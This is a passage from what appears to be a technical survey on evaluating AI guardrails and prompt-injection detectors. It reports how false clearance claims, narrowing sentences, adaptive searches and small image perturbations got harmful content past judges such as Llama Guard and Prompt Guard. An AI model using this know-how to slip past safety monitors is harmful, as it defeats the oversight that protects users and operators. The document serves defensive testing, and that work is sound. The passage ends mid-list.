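As in a jailbreak test, the control should be harmless text that closely matches the attack, because a poorly matched control can make a detector look nearly perfect. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied activation probes in agents built on six open models. The standard test of such probes compares the moment just after an agent has read injected text with other moments from the same attacked run. On this test, a simple classifier reached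 an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

Kale and Vishwanath then used two stricter controls. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. At the default threshold, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. After they added such cases to the training data, the figures fell to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

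Those figures are for applications the probes had seen in training. In new applications, the retrained probes raised even fewer false alarms, but they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed attacks, because the retrained probes were better than the standard probes at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins.

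Harmless test text also has to be the kind of text that would normally appear where the tester puts it. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, a separate study of Jev and similar models, Li (2026) pasted harmless user questions into tool results. A general-purpose LLM used for reference flagged 3.3% of these questions when they were user messages and 25% when they were in tool results. Li then repeated the test with passages from forums, web pages and an encyclopedia, which tools do return, and the LLM flagged none of them in either position. An earlier version of the study advised developers to calibrate separately for tool results, based on the first experiment alone.

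### What the eight systems caught before any attack on the verdict

The moderation task in Li and colleagues' study uses requests from JailbreakBench. The injection task uses InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks hidden in tool results, and the control replaces the attacker's instruction with harmless filler. The next table gives the results before any attempt to sway the verdicts and lists the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 separately.

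| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Injections caught | Harmless tool results flagged | Phishing caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 0% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 0% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 0% | 81% |
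| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | – | 30% | 9% | 52% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | – | 64% | 5% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | – | – | 11% | 4% | – |

Jev and the five general-purpose judges caught 95% to 98% of the injections with no false alarms. Avoiding false alarms was fairly easy in this test, because filler text doesn't resemble an instruction. In Li's separate study, which used different documents and attacks, Jev caught 91% to 93% of the injections inside passages and flagged none of the clean passages. Laya, an open model of the same type, caught only about half.

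Llama Guard 3 did badly on injections because its categories cover harmful content, which a planted instruction often doesn't contain. Prompt Guard 2 also did badly, which is more surprising because it is made to detect injections. It gave most injections very low scores (the median was 0.002), and at the shared threshold of 0.5 it would have caught none. Li and colleagues therefore lowered its threshold, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate, but many harmless cases had identical scores, so the actual rate was 4% to 5%. Prompt Guard 2 was the only system whose threshold was adjusted to the test data, and it still did much worse than the general judges.

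The fourth task asked each judge to choose between finishing the user's task and taking the attacker's action. No judge chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. However, injections raised Jev's average probability for that action by 0.064, more than four times the largest rise for any other judge. This matters to a developer who acts on the probability itself, because the rise could push it over a low threshold. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) separately tested Jev on 510 rebuilt InjecAgent cases and found that injections made it choose the attacker's action 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% with adaptive attacks.

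### False claims about the content

The next table gives attack success rates from Li and colleagues' study for text aimed at the judge's verdict. Each rate covers only the inputs that the judge flagged when the attack was absent.

| Added text | Task | Jev | GPT and GLM judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the judge, or claims of good intent | Moderation | 0–1% | 0–6% |
| False claims that the content was already cleared | Moderation | 0% | Up to 9% |
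| A sentence that narrows the request | Moderation | 9% | 15–56% |
| Strongest combination of false clearance claims | Phishing | 29% | 8–33% |
| False statement about the email's purpose | Phishing | 0% | 0–28% |

Jev's robustness depended heavily on the task. Li and colleagues tried eight ways of falsely claiming, inside Jev's structured input, that the content was approved or harmless. None got a harmful request past Jev. On phishing emails, the same kind of claim got 19% or 24% of the flagged emails through, and a combination got 29%. Claims that stated a verdict on the content worked better than claims that only invoked authority.

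Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of judgment each task needs. A harmful request breaks a stated rule, and adding a false note doesn't change the request. No single cue identifies a phishing email, so a judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and can count a false claim that the email was cleared as one more piece of evidence.

Another difference between the tasks could explain the result. On moderation, one of Jev's questions is whether the text is a jailbreak attempt, and two of the eight false claims raised the jailbreak probability, by 0.10 and 0.15. The phishing task has only one question and no separate check for manipulation. A tester could add a question about tampering to the phishing task and test whether the false claims still work. Li and colleagues suggest a similar defence, naming forged verdicts explicitly in the judge's criteria,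 but did not test it. Their conclusion about judgment-based tasks rests on one collection of English emails.

Jev's 29% is based on only 62 emails, so it is quite uncertain (18% to 40%). With the false claims added, Jev caught about 44 of all 100 phishing emails. GPT-6 Astra caught 64 before the attack and lost a third of them, which left about 43. The GLM judges caught 77 to 81 before the attack and lost 8% to 11%, so they still caught roughly 70 or more. Most of the GLM judges' advantage over Jev under attack existed before the attack.

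The study's largest effect was on Llama Guard 3. It initially caught only 52 of 100 phishing emails, and a single false statement about an email's purpose made it miss 62% of those, so it still caught about 20. Its false alarm rate on ordinary emails was 10%. Variation between repeated queries can't explain the drop in detection, because Llama Guard 3 never changed its answer on an unchanged email.

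The same statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2 in the injection task, raising detection from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that Prompt Guard 2 treats any remark about the input itself as suspicious because it was trained on injections. If so, it might also flag harmless tool results that contain such a remark, so a test would need to include some of these.

Good results on ordinary controls don't rule out this kind of weakness. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026), Jev graded answers under two layouts of the same request and met every control standard in both. In one layout, a tiny edit to wrong answers raised the share Jev accepted from 1% to 26%, while in the other Jev accepted none of the edited answers.

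Li and colleagues also ran an automated search that revised each request using the judge's replies. It succeeded on 5 of 50 moderation requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. The difference could be chance, and the search favoured Jev because most of its phrases came from attacks on general-purpose judges. Jev's speed helped the attacker, since the whole search took about 200 seconds and cost about five cents, compared with 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra.

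### Confidence under attack

The strongest attack on moderation left the harmful request unchanged and added a sentence that asked for a more limited, harmless-looking answer. Jev had flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests without it. The attack had these effects on the 79:

- 60 verdicts stayed at least as strict
- 12 fell from blocking to human review
- 7 fell to a pass, for an attack success rate of 7/79, or 9%
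- 1 of the 19 loosened verdicts kept a confidence of 0.7 or above, for a gate-bypass rate of 1/79, or 1.3%

The single gate bypass was among the 12 that went to review. All 7 requests that passed had low-confidence verdicts, so an operator who sends such verdicts to a person would have caught every one before it reached the assistant.

Seven escapes are too few to establish how often Jev is confidently wrong. If Jev were confident in a third of such escapes, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no confident errors in seven. Li and colleagues also measured gate bypasses only for this attack. The false claims about phishing emails got a larger share past Jev, and its confidence in those cases could be quite different.

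The attack got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, or about 44 of 79. The gap from Jev's 9% is far too large to be chance, but Li and colleagues caution that passing these messages may be correct. GPT-6 Astra may be judging the limited answer requested in the message, which would do little harm, while Jev judges the harmful request quoted inside it. Which is right depends on whether the assistant would keep to the limited answer, and the study did not record what the assistant wrote. One part of the added sentence got nothing past Jev by itself, but it lowered the average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the blocking threshold of 2.0.

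Other studies found confidence less reliable. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured it on decisions inside agents, without an attack. Jev's calibration error was 6.8%, while probabilities taken from a Gemma model averaged 0.98 when only 79% of its decisions were right. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used adaptive attacks on a wide range of Jev's decisions, and 23.5% of those still above a confidence threshold of 0.8 were wrong. An operator should therefore measure confidence on attacked inputs from their own task before using it to select cases for review.

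An attacker can also target the reviewers by making harmless traffic look suspicious. When Li and colleagues added a suspicious-sounding reassurance to harmless requests, the share that the GLM judges did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no change beyond their normal variation.

### Harmless text that resembles an injection

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. For example, a security trainer's question about how prompt injection works uses many of the same words as an actual injection.

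In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out prompts of the kind it was trained on. It flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts selected by topic from public collections, and 48% of another 600 that the researchers wrote to be difficult. These percentages don't estimate the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic, where such prompts are rarer.

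Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the harmless prompts that cause false alarms usually get very high scores. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three detectors, and no threshold gave any of them both an F1 score of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the prompts from public collections. Reviewing only low-confidence results would also miss most of these false alarms.

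Security vocabulary seems to cause some of the false alarms. A simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts the researchers had written, but many remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test could easily miss these remaining false alarms.

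Shire and Kim also ran existing detectors at their default settings:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 37% | 15% |

Prompt Guard 2 has a low false alarm rate but also a low detection rate, so it isn't clearly better than ProtectAI v2 here. DeBERTa-PI would be nearly useless for anyone who writes about security.

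Content moderation models show a milder version of the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in injections. The Granite model's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and its average confidence in the false alarms on three-word prompts was 78%. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but it also missed about half or more of the harmful public prompts in Young's test, so its lack of false alarms may partly reflect a low flagging rate overall.

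### Detectors inside agents that use tools

An AI agent receives database records, confirmations and search results, which look very different from the prompts in most tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on such material. Liu took two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without running a model. These environments contained no planted attacks, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

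The harmless outputs alone separated the detectors sharply. False alarm rates at the default threshold ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard, for example, gave the highest possible score to a routine confirmation that a password had been updated. Such errors accumulate because an agent makes several tool calls per task, and one false alarm can stop the task. The AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs each. If a detector flags 30% of outputs independently, the share of tasks it interrupts is

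1 − 0.70^3.5 ≈ 0.71

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have interrupted 69% of the tasks, close to this estimate. Even a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt about 18% of tasks that involve twenty outputs.

The table shows eight of the detectors. The last three columns give detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate. BIPIA is an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

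| Detector | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0% | 61% | 61% | 32% |
| Prismor | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Sheltron | 29% | 20% | 95% | 57% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
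| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

Across all fifteen detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially unrelated. A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score, for example, would catch 2% of the AgentDojo injections. False alarm rates were more consistent, and a detector that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. Operators can also measure these rates easily, because they need only harmless outputs from their own agent.

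Training data explains much of PIGuard's result. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs and 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but the InjecAgent attacks appeared as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 56% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked.

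The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 61% of the InjecAgent attacks in Liu's τ-bench outputs, but only 11% of the InjecAgent cases in Li and colleagues' study, even though that study allowed it more false alarms. One possible reason is that Liu's harmless outputs have nothing inserted, whereas Li and colleagues put filler where the attack would be. A detector that reacts partly to any added sentence would therefore look better in Liu's test. The attacks also appeared in different contexts, and Liu included strengthened versions of them. Quoting either figure as Prompt Guard 2's detection rate without describing the test would be misleading.

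Liu's detection figures are probably optimistic for real use, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure performance and used fixed attacks from public benchmarks. Attacks that gave the agent an unrelated, harmless task were especially hard to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, where it had trained on similar inputs, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. Such a missed instruction may do little damage by itself, but it shows that an outsider can redirect the agent.

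Changing the format of tool results can reduce false alarms without retraining. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate at its default threshold fell from 20% to 7%, and it still caught about 73% of the injections. But at a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught only 3%, so it remained unsuitable for operators who need false alarms to be rare.

Text format can also affect whether detectors catch injections aimed at web-browsing agents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave detectors the same pages in three text formats, each containing the full injection. One model, GPT-OSS, caught 18% of the attacks it detected in only one of the three formats. Strong general-purpose models also rejected many harmless pages, while a small detector trained for the task had a false alarm rate between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the format.

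The same study tested whether models that can detect an injection also avoid following it. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections that a model followed during a task were ones it had flagged when asked only to detect attacks. A separate detection step could therefore stop many injections that an agent would otherwise follow, even if the same model does both jobs, as long as false alarms don't interrupt too many ordinary tasks.

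## Testing with altered images and other media

An image contains millions of numbers, and an attacker can change each one so slightly that nobody notices. Harmful content can also be plainly visible in an image, for example as written words.

### How a guardrail reads an image

Meta built its image guardrail by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images, as Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*. Like Meta's text-only guardrails, it assesses either the user's prompt or the assistant's answer, but in conversations that include an image. A vision encoder rescales the image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the text.

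Prompts with images can be ambiguous. If someone asks how to buy "this" and attaches a picture of several objects, the right verdict depends on which object they mean. In Meta's own test, which involved no attack, the guardrail missed 38% of harmful prompts but only 8% of harmful answers. It flagged 5% of harmless prompts and 2% of harmless answers.

Each pixel has three colour values, so one chunk holds 940,800 numbers. Suppose the guardrail's score were a simple weighted sum of them, and moving one number across its full range changed the score by 0.00001. If an attacker moved every number by 3% of its range, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score would fall by about 0.3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.0003. Real guardrails aren't weighted sums, but small changes add up in them in the same way, which makes adversarial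 examples possible.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one value in the image:

maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is an original value and x′ᵢ is the altered one. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A budget of 255/255 sets no limit. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, amplified its changes by a factor of 50 to make them visible in print. It also used a second kind of budget, which limits the total size of the change across the image and isn't interchangeable with the first.

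The perturbation budget is a natural horizontal axis for a degradation curve, and text attacks have no equivalent. A budget of zero means the unaltered image, and the unit is the same for every image. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attacker can never do worse with a larger budget. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, either the attack failed to find changes that would have worked or the sample was too small.

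### Written words and combined meanings

Besides pixel changes, there are two other cases to test. In one, the attacker puts harmful words inside the image and adds a harmless-looking instruction. In the other, harm arises only from the combination of image and text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test set for this last case, SIUO, in which the image and text are each safe alone.

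*Omni-UBench* tested 15 models on both of these cases. The models caught an average of 78% of requests written inside images, 43% when the attacker had also encoded the words, and 39% of the harmful combinations in SIUO. The benchmark also includes harmless pictures paired with questions worded like those in image jailbreaks, and the models flagged 46% of these on average.

The table shows five of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 are general-purpose models prompted as judges, and the others are guardrails. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one of the guardrails, which accepts text, images, audio and video in any combination and explains its verdict in writing.

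| Model | Words in image, caught | Encoded words, caught | Harmful combinations, caught | Harmless image with jailbreak-like question, flagged | Harmless image with ordinary question, flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 93% | 71% | 37% | 2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 95% | 58% | 25% | 1% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 51% | 84% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 95% | 67% | 73% | 74% | 21% |
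| OmniGuard 7B | 77% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

Although MultiGuard seems perfect on words inside images, in other tests it evidently reacted to the question rather than the picture. It flagged 84% of harmless pictures when the question sounded like part of a jailbreak, but none when the question was ordinary. It also flagged 79% of another set of requests after a blank image had replaced the original. Odd spelling similarly causes false alarms in text guardrails. OmniGuard, by contrast, raises few false alarms but detects almost no encoded words or harmful combinations.

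Images that are safe alone can also be harmful together. In an example from *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026), one picture shows scattered pills, another an empty medicine bottle and a third a man lying down. Together they suggest a suicide by overdose. Of 287 such sets, OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% and Llama Guard 4 caught 6%. The OpenAI service accepts one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single picture.

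General-purpose models did better but also flagged some harmless sets. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the harmful sets and flagged 33% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 caught 76% and flagged 6%. Lv and colleagues trained their own guardrail, MiShield, which caught 92% and flagged 10%. Its training and test sets came from the same collection, most of which was generated by the same automated process, so it may do worse on images people actually post.

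### Making harmful requests look safe

Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision by altering the images in 100 harmful conversations. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the guardrail, which is realistic because anyone can download it.

| Budget | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful answers missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
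| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

Most of the damage to the prompt check had happened by 8/255, the smallest attack budget tested. Misses rose by 49 points up to that budget, by another 12 points up to 128/255, and not at all after that. The results therefore can't show whether detection collapses at 1/255 or declines steadily up to 8/255.

At the two largest budgets, little of the original picture may remain. That doesn't matter to an attacker whose harmful request is in the text and who adds an image only to mislead the guardrail. If the harmful content is in the picture, a large change might also stop the main model from recognizing it.

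The check on answers held up much better, probably because it relies mainly on the answer's text, which the attacker's image doesn't change. The 22% figure also overstates the risk, because the attacker knew in advance what the assistant would say. Chi and colleagues recommend running both checks. An image would then have to get past both, so at 8/255 this attack would probably let through no more than 22% of harmful conversations.

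### Making harmless images look unsafe

In a footnote, Chi and colleagues mention that an attacker could also make safe conversations look unsafe, but doubt that this is "a useful goal". In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues argue that it is. In their scenario, someone spreads slightly altered photographs of ordinary scenes online, and the guardrail blocks other people's ordinary requests that include them.

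They altered 100 images from each of two public collections and tested them with three kinds of accompanying text. The next table gives the share that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged, as a range across the two collections. (Shi and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but here it is a false alarm rate.)

| Text sent with the image | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts used when making the change | 0% | 98.4–98.8% | 98.8–98.9% |
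| Generic questions about any image | 0% | 76.7–76.8% | 77.6–78.6% |
| Realistic requests about that image | 0% | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |

The zeros result from the test's design, because the researchers kept only images that the guardrail had approved and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm. This guardrail also flags few images that come without text. In *SingGuard* (2026), its F1 score on such pictures of weapons was 0.0025, which means it flagged almost none of them. That may be correct under its policy, since a picture of a gun isn't a request to commit a crime, but it makes the rise to about 80% more striking.

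The false alarm rate was lower, but still high, when the accompanying text differed from the prompts used to alter the images. This matters because the attacker can't know what a stranger will ask about a photograph. Even with no text, the guardrail flagged 75% to 78% of the altered images. The attacker could also choose which type of harm the guardrail reported. In a separate test, it labelled about 80% of the harmless images as violent crime.

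Here too, the curve has nearly leveled off by the smallest attack budget tested. Doubling the budget raised the false alarm rate on realistic requests by only about four points. If requests about the same image tend to get the same verdict, each rate is uncertain by about eight points either way, so even that rise is doubtful. The other three guardrails in the study similarly flagged 70% to 81% of realistic requests at 8/255 and 76% to 86% at 16/255. LLaVA-Guard's rate on generic questions fell from 75.4% to 73.2% at the larger budget, which would not happen with a perfect attack.

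The failure carries over between prompts but rarely between guardrails. Images made to fool one guardrail fooled another less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to different vision encoders. Guardrails built on the same open model may share an encoder, so an operator can't assume that any two will differ. An operator with two unrelated guardrails could require both to flag an image before blocking it. That would stop most of these false alarms, but someone with a harmful image would then need to fool only one guardrail.

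Simple image processing helped a little. At 8/255, compression cut the rate on realistic requests from 78% to 71%, blurring to 67%, and another kind of smoothing to 61%. The attacker in this test hadn't prepared for any of these steps.

Neither attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision was tested at perturbation budgets between zero and 8/255. Tests of the models behind guardrails sometimes use smaller steps. For example, *PDA* (2026) measures a defence for vision-language models at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. No guardrail benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a series of budgets. *Omni-UBench* includes 22 kinds of jailbreak but no such series, and the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image guardrails follow a changed policy, not whether they withstand attacks.

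A tester can fill the gap with a modest set of images altered at perturbation budgets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The set should include harmful images altered to look safe and harmless ones altered to look unsafe. It should also include copies with random noise of the same size, to show whether the guardrail is reacting to the attack or to any disturbance.

### Why mass false alarms are a failure

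A guardrail's false alarms harm the people whose requests it refuses, so blocking too much is not a safe way to fail. A wrong label such as "violent crimes" could also count against a user's account if the service penalises repeated violations.

Wrongly flagged images also take up reviewers' time. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless image requests a day, wrongly flags 1% of them, and sends those to reviewers. If 2% of the images are altered and the guardrail flags 80% of those, wrong flags rise from 1,000 a day to almost 2,600. A team that can check 1,500 a day falls further behind every day, and harmful cases wait in the same queue.

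The operator then has a reason to loosen the guardrail. Raising the threshold lets more harmful requests through, and it might not unblock the altered images if the attack gives them scores close to 1. Switching off the image check removes any protection against harmful images. An attack that at first causes only false alarms can therefore lead to harmful content getting through.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the false alarms in experiments, not on a live service. The attacker needs the guardrail's weights and must get enough altered images into circulation to have an effect, so operators who keep their guardrail's weights private are less exposed. Anyone who uses a guardrail with open weights should track its false alarm rate on ordinary images and investigate a sudden rise before changing the threshold.

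### UniGuard and what came after it

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is meant to neutralise altered images instead of detecting them. It adds a fixed pattern of noise to every image and a fixed piece of text to every prompt, both chosen to make harmful answers less likely. It doesn't classify or block anything, so it isn't a guardrail in the usual sense.

On LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, UniGuard cut the attack success rate from 81.6% to 25.2%. An attack counted as successful if software rated the answer as toxic, threatening, profane or similar, so the test measured offensive language more than whether the model gave dangerous help. Simpler defenses achieved much of the same reduction, with slight blurring of the images cutting the rate to 39.0% and compression cutting it to 37.7%.

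Adding text chosen by an optimisation program barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images, which went from 82.0% to 81.8%. A plain handwritten instruction gave almost the same protection but lowered accuracy to 77.2%. With the image noise alone, raising the noise budget from 32/255 to 64/255 cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 38.8%, but the stronger noise hid details that the model needed. Oh and colleagues suggest 32/255 as a compromise. Their design assumes that attackers can't see the added noise and text.

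Since then, developers have mostly built classifiers that assess the image and text together. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares its own guardrail with eight families of these classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL. Unlike UniGuard, they can block a request and name the rule it breaks, but Shi and colleagues fooled classifiers of this kind.

### Audio and video

The simplest audio guardrail transcribes speech and checks the transcript, so it can't detect a gunshot or recognise that a speaker is a child. It also depends on the transcription, and *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that inaudible changes to a recording can make this check much less effective.

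*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) pairs a transcript check with a classifier that works on the sound itself. Written rules combine their scores. For example, a rule can block a recording only if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both reach their thresholds.

On the speech part of the researchers' own benchmark, AudioGuard was right about both the voice and the content 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3. Most of that gap is in recognising voices, because Gemini 3 judged the content alone correctly in 93% of cases. AudioGuard scored 83% with all its thresholds set to 0.5, but only 22% with them at 0.1 and 33% at 0.9.

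Background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy only slightly, from 83% to 79%, but Kang, Fang and Li tested just one noise condition, and the noise was not designed to fool the guardrail. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle than background noise. The models in *Omni-UBench* caught an average of 60% of jailbreaks in deliberately distorted audio. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), an input guardrail lowered the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%.

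*SafeLens* (2026) points out that a verdict on a video can depend on how events unfold, and that checking video with large models takes a lot of computation. Checking only some frames reduces that computation. *BLM-Guard* (2026) adapts general models to moderate short video advertisements by giving them evenly spaced frames and a transcript. If a system checks one frame every 7.5 seconds, a silent three-second scene has a 60% chance of falling between two checked frames.

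Results on video also vary greatly between test sets. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B had an F1 score of 0.97 on one collection in *Omni-UBench* but detected only 8% of the harmful videos in another. The average detection rate on the second collection was 42%. MultiGuard detected 98% but also flagged 55% of blank videos.

No image, audio or video benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot a guardrail's detection against a graded scale of attack strength. Reasonable scales would be the loudness of added noise relative to the speech for audio, and the share of altered frames for video.

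## Testing against people and programs that adapt to the guardrail

A fixed set of attacks can show that a guardrail is weak but not that it is robust, because an attacker who fails with one attack can change it and try again. Let A be every attack that someone could make, and T the ones that the tester ran. Since T is part of A,

lowest detection rate over A ≤ lowest detection rate over T

The detection rate measured in testing is therefore an upper bound on robustness, apart from sampling error. If a guardrail detects at least 97% of the prompts from every published attack, its worst-case detection rate could be anywhere from near zero to 97%.

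In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the guardrail responds and revises the attack. This can greatly lower the guardrail's measured robustness. In a small adaptive test by Xin and colleagues, one attack's success rate with OpenAI's moderation filter in place rose from 28% to 88%. Even an adaptive test gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have found a better attack, so the result is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

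### What an adaptive test has to declare

A test report should state what the attacker could see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the system's full internal workings, its output with scores, or only its final output. Scores help an attacker a great deal. If a guardrail blocks requests that score 0.50 or higher, and rewording a request lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.80, the request is still refused, and only an attacker who sees scores can tell that the rewording helped.

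An attacker may have different access to the guardrail than to the main model. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that rates requests on a numerical scale, and it defines the attacker more carefully than many papers do. The attacker may know the main model's internals or see only its answers, has a limited number of rounds, and succeeds when an external judge decides that the answer is harmful. But the definition leaves open whether the attacker sees the guardrail's score. It also assumes that the judge is reliable.

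The report should also state how many queries and hours the test allowed, since even an unchanging attack succeeds more often with more attempts. It should define what counted as success and describe the testers' experience, their pay, and what they knew about the guardrail's design.

Test results can also depend on which release of a model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. If a tester reports only that "the model" resisted an attack, readers can't tell whether those safeguards stopped it.

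### Twelve published defences, and whether cost counts

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. This rate is the share of all cases in which the attack achieved its goal, including cases the defence had not caught before. Several of the defences change the main model's instructions or training instead of adding a guardrail, so the result doesn't measure guardrails alone, but it does show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

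Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources their attacks used, because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the defence rather than one attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that difficulty can protect a system when an attack needs more computation than current technology can supply, as with good encryption. A defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer that protection.

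An operator still has reasons to care how much effort and money an attack takes. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that an attacker may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff before the attack succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models also give governments and companies time to prepare, because they delay the moment when dangerous uses become cheap and widespread.

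Making attacks take more effort protects a hosted service, which can suspend accounts, far more than it protects an open guardrail, which people can attack in private. A test report can serve operators of both by stating whether anyone beat the guardrail and how much effort that took.

### Turning a written policy into a classifier

The strongest evidence that a guardrail can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them mainly on text that language models had written from a list of rules, which they call a constitution. The process has five steps:

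1. The developers list forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, buying or purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals is permitted.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
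3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and casting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
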